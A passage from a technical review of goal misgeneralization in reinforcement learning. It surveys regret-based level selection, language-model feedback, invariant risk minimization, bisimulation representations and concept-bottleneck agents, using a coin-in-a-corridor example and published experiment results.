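- The "node" reward encourages the agent to set one variable to a chosen value while keeping its other behaviour much the same.
- The "loss" reward is simply the model's prediction error.

On a map with randomly placed items, random actions were enough to find the correct graph. On the other two maps, random actions and training on the game's ordinary reward found it extremely rarely or never. The experiments found it more often. The loss reward worked best, while training on the other two rewards stopped producing good experiments as the environment became more complex.

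Random exploration can fail even when it would eventually try everything. Volodin and colleagues describe an environment where the informative state comes after n correct choices in a row, so a random policy reaches it in roughly 1 in 2ⁿ episodes, or about one in a million when n = 20.

The study is limited as evidence about goals because it used hand-designed variables and measured whether the graph was correct, rather than what an agent using it would pursue. The method can also run only the experiments that the agent's actions allow. The agent in the grid world can get rid of its key, but the corridor agent can't move the coin, so a reward for prediction error would never lead it to distinguish the coin from cell 5.

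### Choosing levels by regret

The training process can change things that the agent can't, such as where the coin starts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy, to choose levels. Their method trains the agent against an "adversary", an algorithm that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. In the corridor:

| Policy | Reward, coin in cell 5 | Reward, coin in cell 1 | Average, coin in cell 1 in 2% of episodes | Highest regret |
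|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10 | 0 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Always left | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the agent always goes right, the adversary puts the coin in cell 1 every time. If the agent switches to always going left, the adversary moves the coin back to cell 5. Only a policy of going to the coin leaves the adversary no regret to exploit. Nobody needs to know what the proxy is, or even that there is one.

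Regret works better for this purpose than low reward. Suppose some levels have a coin that no agent can reach. An adversary that minimizes reward could keep choosing those levels, and the agent would learn nothing from them. An adversary that maximizes regret would avoid them because their regret is zero.

The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization within the available levels. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the one used after training. This bound holds however rare the informative levels were in the original distribution.

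Real training only approximates this. The methods tested included PLR⊥, which keeps replaying levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also makes small edits to them. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal with 1% of levels informative, while domain randomisation needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret values succeeded in all three tasks even when only 1 level in 100,000 was informative.

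Calculating regret exactly requires a solver for each level, which is rarely available. In practice, regret is estimated by comparing the agent's current performance with its best score so far in that level. In keys and chests, agents rarely got a high score by chance in the informative levels, so the estimate missed much of the regret in those levels, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. If there were no informative levels, the methods could succeed only if the edits could create them. The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in those unusual levels, where a designer may have checked it least.

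### Asking a language model what might go wrong

A language model may be able to suggest which levels to try. Nait El Barj and Sautory tested this in the cheese maze in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024). They trained an agent for 50 million steps, paused training, and gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task with examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It also listed other possible problems, but the researchers followed up only this one.

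They then put the agent in mazes with cheese in random places and recorded 158 attempts. GPT-4 compared pairs of attempts, and they trained a reward model on its choices. The agent trained for another 25 million steps in its original mazes, with this model's reward instead of the game's. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of mazes itself, but it was right 77% of the time about whether a given path reached the cheese.

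Compared with an agent that used the game's reward throughout, the new agent did better on randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten region sizes and about the same for the other three. The largest improvement was at size 4. The paper describes one agent for each method, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Performance did not improve at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training. The reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but the agent never trained in them. In the agent's own mazes, a reward for reaching the cheese arrives at the same moment as a reward for reaching the corner. Even a reward model that had identified the cause of reward perfectly would have given this agent no incentive to change its behaviour. The policy has to train on data that separate the cheese from the corner, or the agent has to plan using the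 reward model.

### What would a causal representation add?

An agent may not need a causal representation once it has levels that separate the cause of reward from its correlates. The CoinRun agents and the agents trained with regret both used ordinary convolutional networks. Causal methods still need such data, as do invariance penalties, which favour features whose relation to reward stays the same across environments, and reward models that learn from human preferences.

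A causal representation might reduce how much informative data an agent needs. De Haan and colleagues' results support this, since separate variables let their learner test a few dozen possible causes instead of a billion combinations. But their task was imitation, and their method also used rewards, which ordinary behavioral cloning doesn't use.

A causal graph might also help an agent decide which experiments to run, but the evidence for this is weaker. Volodin and colleagues' most successful reward used only the model's prediction error. An ordinary world model has prediction errors too, so an agent could compute this reward without a causal graph.

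A third possible benefit is generating situations that never occurred in training. Ding and colleagues train for the worst plausible distribution of the hidden factors, which changes brightness and traffic in a structured way instead of adding similar noise to everything. They prove that, under some large shifts, this earns at least T/8 more reward than a standard robust policy in tasks with T steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their practical algorithm also outperformed the alternatives in eight driving and robot manipulation tasks.

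For goals, however, an imagined situation is only as informative as the reward attached to it. A corridor agent whose causal model has a separate variable for the coin's position could imagine the coin in cell 1. If the designer's reward function scores the imagined episode, the agent learns that cell 5 gives no reward without the coin. If the agent's own reward model scores it, and has learned to reward cell 5, the imagined episode will confirm the mistake.

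None of these experiments trains agents with causal and ordinary representations on the same informative levels and then compares which goals they pursue. The CoinRun experiment could be extended to do this. Researchers could train one group of agents on pixels and another on separate variables for the agent, coin and walls, and vary the share of levels with randomly placed coins below 2%. If causal representations help, the second group should need a smaller share of these levels than the first to start going to the coin.

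## Can features that stay predictive across environments identify the cause of reward?

Training episodes often come from several environments, where an "environment" means the data collected under one set of conditions, such as in one building or on one set of levels. Ordinary training pools these episodes. But if a feature predicts reward better in one environment than in another, the difference suggests that the feature isn't the cause. Invariance methods use this evidence to select features whose relation to reward is the same in every training environment.

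### Causes persist while correlations vary

Jonas Peters and two colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as invariant causal prediction. It assumes that environments differ because of interventions on a causal model. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) explain in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that these interventions may change anything except the mechanism that produces the target from its direct causes. The method fits a separate regression in each environment for each subset of the variables, and looks for subsets whose errors have the same distribution in every environment.

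Testing every subset of variables for stable predictions across environments works only if somebody has already supplied meaningful variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to neural networks that learn their own features from pixels. In its example of a classifier for photographs of cows, if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, so the classifier should ignore grass.

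Suppose the coin in the corridor is in cell 5 in 90% of episodes in environment A and 80% of episodes in environment B. In the remaining episodes, it is in cell 1. The agent collects data by walking to a randomly chosen end.

| What happened | Probability of reward in A | Probability of reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached cell 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reached cell 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Touched the coin | 1 | 1 |

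Only touching the coin has the same relation to reward in both environments, so an invariance method selects it.

### The objective and its penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises the total error over the training environments, on the condition that the same w is the best possible classifier for those features in every environment. Because that problem is hard to solve directly, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

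Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w = 1} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ]

R^e(Φ) is the prediction error in environment e, and minimising it alone would be ordinary training. In the second term, w is a multiplier fixed at 1, and the gradient measures whether scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment. If larger predictions would reduce the error in A and smaller ones would reduce it in B, the predictor is a compromise between the two, and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the prediction error.

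For example, we can score a reward as 1 and no reward as 0 in the episodes that end in cell 5, and measure squared error. A predictor that relies on the cell does best by predicting 0.85. Its errors in the two environments add up to 0.255. The gradients are −0.085 in A and +0.085 in B, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is about 0.014. A predictor that relies on touching the coin has no error and no penalty.

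The penalty depends on how much the environments differ. With the coin in cell 5 in 99% and 98% of episodes, it would be about 75 times smaller. With 90% in both, it would vanish, even though a tenth of the episodes contradict "cell 5 gives reward". *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) objects to IRM's reliance on differences between environments, arguing that a learner shouldn't need a second dataset to discover that grass is not a cow. It proposes requiring stricter consistency within the data, but concedes that a few images wrongly labelled "cow" might then lead the learner to discard the features of real cows.

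If the coin is always in cell 5 in both environments, reaching cell 5 and touching the coin both predict reward perfectly. Both have zero error and zero penalty, so the method can't distinguish them. Two identical environments are equivalent to one, and *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out that the invariance condition has no effect with only one environment. Splitting the episodes into random groups wouldn't help, because the groups would follow the same distribution. The same problem affects any feature that always accompanies the coin. For example, if every coin is yellow, the method can't distinguish touching the coin from touching something yellow.

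### When does the penalty make a difference?

Touching the coin predicts reward perfectly in both the 90% and 80% environments, so ordinary training should also favour that feature if it finds the best predictor. The penalty matters more when a correlate predicts reward better than the cause does.

Arjovsky and colleagues built such a case from images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped the label at random in a quarter of the images, so even a perfect reading of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. An ordinary network was 87.4% accurate in training but 17.1% accurate in the test, because it relied mainly on colour. The IRM network was 70.8% accurate in training and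 66.9% in the test. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% in the test, so IRM removed most of the dependence on colour.

CoinRun is different because the coin predicts reward perfectly, but the agent ignores it. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that invariance could help in such cases too, because spurious correlations are often simpler than the true relation and ordinary training tends towards simple solutions. They support this with a small mathematical example rather than an experiment.

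### From predicting reward to choosing actions

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, extended invariance from classifiers, which predict one label, to agents, which have to predict the rewards that follow a whole sequence of actions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of reinforcement learning. In a block MDP, the agent sees an observation generated by the state rather than the state itself, and each observation could have come from only one state. A robot washing dishes, for example, may see many different images of the same dirty plate, depending on the wallpaper, but each image shows where the plate is and how dirty it is. The environments share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards, and differ only in how they look.

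Zhang and colleagues prove that it is sufficient for an agent to keep all the causal ancestors of reward, meaning its direct causes, their causes, and so on. The direct causes alone aren't enough. In CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but future rewards also depend on how fast the cart and pole are moving, because the speeds determine the next position and angle. Two observations that agree on all the causal ancestors give the same reward and lead to equivalent situations under the same actions, a form of equivalence called bisimulation.

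In the corridor, touching the coin directly causes reward, but an agent that kept only the variable for touching it would have no information about which way to walk. It also needs variables for its own cell and the coin's cell.

Zhang and colleagues give two algorithms. The first works with named variables and linear relations:

1. Use invariant causal prediction to find the direct causes of reward.
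2. Find the direct causes of each variable found so far.
3. Stop when the search turns up no new variables.

The second algorithm uses neural networks to learn from images. One encoder extracts a description that all environments share, and another extracts whatever is specific to one environment. The shared description has to predict the reward and its own next value, and the two descriptions together have to reconstruct the next image. A classifier also learns to identify the environment from the shared description, and training adjusts the first encoder to make the classifier's output as uncertain as possible. This pushes the encoder to leave out details that differ between environments, such as the background colour.

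### What the block MDP experiments tested

The experiments cover four settings, and Zhang and colleagues report the results mostly as curves rather than scores:

- **Three variables.** The first algorithm saw data from three environments and dropped an irrelevant variable. A linear predictor using the other two had no error in new environments, while the error of one using all three grew without limit as the researchers pushed the irrelevant variable to extreme values.
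- **Background colour.** In Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, the second algorithm trained on two background colours and predicted what would happen under two new ones. It did better than the same algorithm with one training colour, a model trained on pooled data, and IRM, which the researchers found "very brittle to tune".
- **Camera angle.** An imitator trained on two camera angles made more errors from a new one, but its errors grew more slowly than those of the alternatives.
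- **A misleading sensor.** In a task where a cart swings up a pole, the researchers added an input equal to one of the true inputs multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 in the test. They also added noise to the true input, to make the misleading one more attractive. The second algorithm lost much less performance in the test than an ordinary agent trained on both environments, or one with the IRM penalty on its critic.

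The last experiment comes closest to testing goals because it trained a complete agent by reinforcement learning. But the agent that did badly may simply have lost the ability to control the pole.

All four experiments changed something irrelevant to reward, whereas CoinRun and the cheese maze move a cause of reward. The proofs cover only the first kind of change, because intervening on reward's ancestors could change the transitions between hidden states. Moving the coin before an episode starts doesn't change those transitions, so the agent's cell and the coin's cell would still be the right variables to keep. However, the algorithm would have trouble finding them. Its shared description is supposed to contain no information about which environment the agent is in, but if the coin is in cell 5 more often in environment A than in B, the coin's position is evidence of the environment. The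 pressure to exclude such information would therefore discourage the algorithm from keeping the coin's position, even though the agent needs it.

### How invariance methods fail

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed IRM in a model where some features have a fixed relation to the label and others' relation to it varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM reliably finds the predictor that uses only the fixed features if there are more training environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer environments, some predictor that also uses varying features satisfies IRM's condition and has lower error, so IRM selects it instead.

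This happens because several unreliable features can combine into one that looks reliable. Suppose the corridor has a torch and a banner, each hanging at one end, and the coin is equally likely to be at either end:

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Torch hangs at the coin's end | 90% | 80% |
| Banner hangs at the coin's end | 80% | 90% |
| Coin is in cell 5, if both hang there | 97.3% | 97.3% |
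| Coin is in cell 5, if they hang at opposite ends | 50% | 50% |

The number of signs at cell 5 is invariant if the two signs err independently, even though neither sign is invariant on its own. If the agent's view of the coin were blurry and right only 75% of the time, also using this number would improve its predictions in both environments without violating IRM's condition. But in a new level with both signs at the wrong end, the signs would outweigh the agent's view of the coin.

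More environments may not solve the problem for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the varying features on almost all the training data but relies on them in environments that look sufficiently different. When there are many varying features, the predictor's penalty is so small that detecting it could take an exponentially large number of examples. They prove that such predictors exist but don't show that training finds them. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments, but the coloured digits they used had only one varying feature, and a game screen may have hundreds.

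Benchmark results are also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. Both researchers had also co-written the IRM paper. In unseen environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

When the researchers chose the settings using held-out training data, IRM scored 51.8% on the coloured digits and ordinary training scored 52.0%, averaged across the choices of test environment. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM can find the better predictor, but someone who has only the training environments may not know which settings to choose, because choosing those that do best on held-out training data favours reliance on colour.

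Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that these datasets are the right test. In all but the coloured digits, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Average performance on such datasets is therefore weak evidence of how much IRM helps when a feature's correlation with reward changes, which is the case that matters for goal misgeneralization.

### An agent's own behaviour can hide the difference

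In reinforcement learning, whether a feature looks invariant also depends on the policy that collects the data. The corridor figures came from an agent that walked to a random end. An agent that always goes to the coin reaches cell 5 only when the coin is there, so reaching cell 5 gives reward with probability 1 in both environments. A reward model trained only on this agent's episodes couldn't distinguish the two features, even though the coin moves.

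*Breaking Habits* (2025) studies this kind of error, which earlier work named policy confounding, in which an agent's habits create correlations between what it observes and the reward it gets. The paper argues that training with the advantage function weakens these correlations. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy would get on average from the same state. Using it changes how much each state and action counts in training, depending on how often the policy produces them. In three simple environments, the resulting representations relied more on causal factors. This method doesn't require separate environments, but if the coin never moves in training, the agent still can't learn what happens when it does.

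The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes applying the invariance penalty to the critic as well, penalising it when its prediction errors behave differently across environments. This could correct the estimates that guide training, but the mismatch between actor and critic in CoinRun suggests that a better critic wouldn't guarantee a better actor.

### What does an invariant reward predictor imply about the goal?

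If the method succeeds, the corridor agent's reward model depends only on touching the coin. An agent that plans with this reward model and an accurate world model will walk to the coin wherever it is. But an agent that adjusts its policy directly gains nothing, because even a perfect reward model only reproduces the reward the game already provides.

A reward model is more useful when the true reward isn't available. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) adds an invariance penalty while learning a reward function from demonstrations. It then changes the dynamics of simulated robots and trains new policies on the learned reward. This tests whether the reward function still works in new conditions, but not whether a policy trained before the change keeps its goal afterwards.

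Applying invariance to the policy itself doesn't easily close this gap, because IRM's condition is hard to transfer from predictions to actions. A predictor that relies on cell 5 fails the condition because the right prediction is 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B. But for a policy based only on the agent's own cell, the best choice is to walk right in both environments. "Always walk right" is therefore invariant in the sense that no other policy using the same information does better in either environment. It earns 8.5 per episode on average, compared with 10 for going to the coin, and only this difference in reward favours the intended goal.

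## What does a bisimulation representation keep, and what can it discard?

Bisimulation methods can work with a single training environment, whereas invariance methods need data from several that differ in the right way. Bisimulation methods train an encoder to represent two states alike when the same actions lead to the same rewards from both. The encoder should then discard any other differences between the states, such as the wallpaper or the weather.

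Computer scientists devised bisimulation to check whether any test could distinguish two processes by their behavior. Researchers later adapted it to Markov decision processes, as *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) recounts. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

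### Turning the equivalence into a distance

This definition is too strict for most purposes, because two states whose rewards differ by a millionth count as completely different. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) therefore introduced a distance, which is 0 for bisimilar states and grows as their behaviour diverges. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) gives it in this form:

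d(s, s′) = max_a [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · W_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

The distance between two states s and s′ is the largest sum of two terms over all actions a. The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the distance between the distributions of next states, multiplied by the discount factor γ.

W_d is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance (*Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, 2012). If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth spread over the possible next states, W_d is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. For example, suppose an action leads to state A for certain from s, but from s′ it leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. If A and B are 10 apart, then W_d is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If A and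 B differ only in their wallpaper, they are 0 apart, so W_d is 0.

The definition is circular because d appears on both sides, but it has exactly one solution. We can find it by starting with every distance at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

### How far apart are two positions of the coin?

In the corridor, take two states with the agent in cell 3, one with the coin in cell 5 and the other with the coin in cell 1. Let γ be 0.9. Moves are certain, so W_d is just the distance between the two next states. We can work backwards from the ends:

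- **Agent in cell 4.** A step right gives 10 if the coin is in cell 5 and 0 if it is in cell 1, and the episode ends either way. The distance is 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10.
- **Agent in cell 2.** A step left gives 0 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the distance is again 10.
- **Agent in cell 3.** Neither step gives a reward, and both lead to a pair of states that are 10 apart. The distance is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

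An agent that goes for the coin would earn a discounted reward of 9 from either state. A representation that stored only this value for each state could therefore merge them. The bisimulation metric separates them because the same step leads towards the coin in one and away from it in the other. An encoder that matched this metric everywhere would keep the coin's position.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

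Exact calculation is impractical for images. According to *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, the cost of a single Wasserstein distance grows faster than the cube of the number of states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, proposed an approximation called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It trains an encoder so that the distance between two codes matches the bisimulation distance between the states. (Amy Zhang also led the work on block MDPs.) The loss for a pair of states i and j is:

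J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂(z_i, a_i), P̂(z_j, a_j)) )²

- z_i and z_j are the codes, and ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between their entries.
- r_i and r_j are the rewards that the agent received.
- P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next code as a bell-shaped distribution. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for such distributions.

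The loss is 0 when the distance between the codes equals the reward difference plus the discounted difference between the predicted futures. Training adjusts the codes in the first term but holds those inside P̂ fixed, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by changing the target.

The training loop repeats these steps:

1. Encode the current image, choose an action and store what happens.
2. Draw a batch of stored experiences and pair each with another at random.
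3. Update the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic's errors also adjust the encoder.
4. Update the encoder with the loss above.
5. Update P̂ to predict the next code better.

### An encoder can be exact in training and omit the coin

In the corridor's training episodes the coin is always in cell 5, so every pair of states differs only in the agent's cell. The following codes reproduce all the true distances between those states:

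| Agent's cell | Code |
|---|---|
| 2 | (8.1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 9, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 10) |
| 1 or 5 (episode over) | (0, 0, 0) |

For example, cells 3 and 4 are 19 apart. A step right gives a reward of 0 from cell 3 and 10 from cell 4, a difference of 10. The step leads from cell 3 to cell 4, but from cell 4 it ends the episode. Cell 4 and the end of the episode are 10 apart, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. The codes for cells 3 and 4 also differ by 9 + 10 = 19.

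This encoder makes no error in training, but it keeps only the agent's cell. An agent in cell 3 gets the code (0, 9, 0) even when the coin is in cell 1, so two states that are 9 apart have the same code. No policy that uses only these codes can find the coin at both ends.

The loss doesn't force the encoder to discard the coin's position. An encoder that kept it could fit the training pairs equally well, and which encoder training produces depends on inductive bias. But the method uses training rewards to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and the coin's position explains none of the differences in reward in these episodes. The encoder can therefore discard information about the intended goal for the same reason it discards the wallpaper.

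Zhang, McAllister and colleagues contrast their method with encoders that learn to reconstruct the image and so have to store irrelevant details such as clouds. An encoder trained this way might not store the coin's position either. In CoinRun's training levels the coin is always beside the end wall, so a decoder could learn to draw it there without any record of where it was.

### What the causal theorem assumes

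Relying on earlier work on block MDPs, the same paper states that bisimulation keeps exactly the causal ancestors of reward. It also proves that an encoder whose distances equal the bisimulation metric holds information about all of these ancestors. Changing an ancestor can change some present or future reward, so the distance can be greater than 0, while changing any other variable affects no reward and gives a distance of 0.

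These results need several assumptions:

- The environment is a block MDP.
- The state divides into variables, and a causal graph describes how they affect one another from one step to the next.
- The distances between codes match the metric for all states, including those absent from training.
- For the claim that reward predictions survive changes to distractors, the predictor is linear.

The corridor encoder violates the third assumption. The coin's position is a causal ancestor of reward in the full corridor, but the encoder matches the metric only where the coin never moves.

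Zhang, McAllister and colleagues bound the error in a state's value that results from an imperfect encoder by (2ε + 2𝓛) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where ε measures how coarsely similar states are grouped, c is the weight on future differences, and 𝓛 is the encoder's largest error over all states. In the corridor, the encoder's largest error is 10, for example when the agent is in cell 4 and the coin could be at either end. Their version of the metric multiplies reward differences by 1 − c, so with c = 0.9 this error becomes 1. Even with ε at 0, the bound is 2 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 200, while no state in the corridor is worth more than 10.

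Varying the coin's position would push the encoder to store it. Random pairing might even help when the coin is rarely moved. If all episodes are equally long and the coin is in cell 1 in 2% of them, about 4% of random pairs include both positions. The codes above would give large errors on many of those pairs.

### The policy can hide the difference again

In DBC's theory, the metric compares what happens when the agent follows its current policy, instead of taking the maximum over actions, which is hard to compute for images. The metric therefore depends on the policy.

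This can be a problem in the corridor even if the coin moves in training. Suppose the agent has learned to go to the coin. From cell 3 it receives rewards of 0 and then 10 whichever end the coin is at, so the policy-dependent distance between the two states is 0, even though the agent has to step right in one and left in the other. An encoder that matched this distance exactly would merge the states, and the policy would lose the information needed to pick the right direction.

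In practice, other parts of training work against this. The critic has to predict a return of 9 for a step right when the coin is in cell 5, and 7.29 when it is in cell 1, so its errors would tend to separate the codes. DBC also uses stored actions from earlier policies. But these corrections don't come from the metric the agent is converging towards.

The policy-dependent metric can also keep information it should discard. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, prove that the original metric removes noise perfectly if the noise evolves independently and doesn't affect reward, but they give a counterexample for the policy-dependent version. Suppose one action gives a reward of 9 now and another gives 10 a step later. With γ = 0.9, the two are equally good overall, so an optimal policy could choose the first against one background and the second against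 another. The immediate rewards would then differ, and so would the codes, although only the background had changed.

### Experiments with distracting backgrounds

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on nine simulated control tasks, with ten runs for each. The backgrounds were plain, contained moving coloured circles, or showed natural videos. With plain backgrounds, SLAC, a method that reconstructs images, generally did best. With natural videos, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. An agent trained with the circles also coped with videos it had never seen.

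It gives figures for a driving task, in which a simulated car had to get as far as possible along a busy highway in 1,000 time steps without a collision. DBC's competitors here included DeepMDP, which trains an encoder to predict the reward and its own next code. These are averages over 100 episodes:

| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes reaching 100 metres | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven (metres) | 123.2 | 106.7 | 179.0 |
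| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC drove furthest, but DeepMDP had milder crashes. The researchers used only three runs per method for this task.

They also successfully reused an encoder trained on walking to train new policies for standing and running. They expect such transfer when the new reward depends on a subset of the old reward's causal ancestors. Transfer shouldn't work for picking up objects, because an encoder trained on walking would discard information about the objects. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) argues more generally that a bisimulation representation suits a known reward but may leave out features needed for control if the reward doesn't depend on enough of them.

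### Where do the gains come from?

Later researchers changed how DBC measures distance. In 2021, Mete Kemertas and Tristan Aumentado-Armstrong capped the size of the codes, based on the largest distance the rewards allow. MICo pairs possible next states independently instead of finding the pairing with the smallest average distance. This is easier to compute, but it can put a positive distance between two states that behave identically. SimSR measures the distance between codes by the angle between them. *PAMD* (2026) argues that performance depends on how well a method's target distance fits the distance it uses between codes.

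Luo and colleagues compared DBC, four successors, SAC and DeepMDP across 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC was the worst overall. SAC and DeepMDP, which use no bisimulation metric, were strong. The gap is visible in the three tasks that the original DBC paper featured most prominently, here with still greyscale photographs in the background and a maximum score of 1,000:

| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
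|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 972.2 | 926.4 | 558.5 |
| Cheetah run | 376.5 | 289.7 | 210.6 |
| Walker walk | 640.0 | 931.5 | 502.5 |

Each score averages only five runs, and some uncertainties are very large, so the overall ranking is more reliable than any single row. Luo and colleagues also report that Manan Tomar and colleagues had earlier found that a simple method like DeepMDP outperformed DBC.

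Some successors did much better than DBC. SimSR led on most tasks where the agent received numbers instead of images, and RAP led on most image tasks. To find out why, Luo and colleagues removed or added individual components. SimSR depended heavily on self-prediction, which trains the encoder to predict its own next code. Layer normalisation, a standard way of rescaling a network's outputs, also had a large effect. On one difficult task with noisy inputs, it raised DeepMDP's score from 168.3 to 925.8, about the same as SimSR's. RAP's published settings, which the comparison kept, almost switch off metric learning.

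The most direct test trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. To score the encoder, Luo and colleagues used a "denoising factor":

DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between codes for observations that differ only in noise, and N is the average distance for observations chosen at random. An encoder that ignores noise completely but still separates states scores 1. The metric loss removed some noise, but less than self-prediction did, and adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally did not help. The benefit of these methods may therefore come from learning to predict what happens next rather than from matching a bisimulation distance.

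### Removing noise is different from keeping the goal

Like the block MDP experiments, these experiments change only things that don't affect reward, so they provide little evidence about goal misgeneralization. Luo and colleagues' harder tests use different backgrounds in training and evaluation but keep the starting states, dynamics and rewards the same, whereas moving the coin changes the starting state.

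The denoising factor wouldn't reveal a missing coin either. If we add changing wallpaper to the corridor and use the codes from the table above, P is 0 because the wallpaper never affects the codes, and N is positive because the codes vary with the agent's cell. The encoder scores a perfect 1, although it has discarded the coin, which is the only thing that gives reward. The random observations come from the agent's own experience, where the coin is always in cell 5.

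Even removing distractions seems to need varied data. All the methods in the comparison struggled with new still backgrounds after training on a single one. Luo and colleagues suggest that videos make adaptation easier because they vary over time.

Removing reward from the comparison doesn't obviously help. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) groups states by how they change under the agent's policy, without a reward term. This avoids tying the representation to one reward, but in the corridor the coin doesn't affect how the agent moves, so comparing movements does little to make the encoder keep information about the coin. A better test would be to move the coin after training and measure whether the encoder's codes change, and then whether the agent changes direction.

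## Can concept bottlenecks reveal and correct shortcut goals?

A bisimulation encoder turns each image into a list of unlabelled numbers, so a designer can't tell by reading the list whether the agent is tracking the coin. A concept bottleneck replaces the list with a layer of human-readable quantities, such as the distance to a ball. All information must pass through this layer before the agent chooses an action, so a person can see which quantities the agent relies on and remove any that it shouldn't use.

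In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents of this kind for Atari games. They called them Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, because information passes through several bottlenecks in a row.

### From pixels to a decision tree

A SCoBot chooses an action in three steps, and a fourth step makes its policy readable:

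1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as category, position and colour.
2. A set of functions calculates relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network picks an action based on these relations.
4. After training, an algorithm called VIPER converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action.

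Reward trains only the network in step 3. People write the relation functions in advance, and in most of the experiments a program called OCAtari supplied the objects by reading the game's memory. A SCoBot playing Pong therefore received the ball's position as a separate quantity from the start and never had to discover that there was a ball.

Users can guide training by removing objects, properties, relations or actions that they consider unnecessary. They can also add a reward based on the relations:

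R^exp = Σ α_g · g

Here g is the value of a relation and α_g is a weight the user chooses. For example, a negative weight on the distance between the paddle and the ball penalises the agent for being far from the ball.

Across nine games, SCoBots did about as well as or better than deep agents, which used an ordinary convolutional network to choose actions directly from the screen.

### Following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

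In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of a SCoBot that played well and found a decision that depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed to be largely ignoring the ball.

This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames played by a random agent, the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball had a correlation of 0.996. The researchers note that the ball flickers on the screen, which could make the paddle a more reliable guide. That explanation fits the deep agents better than the SCoBots, whose object positions came from the game's memory.

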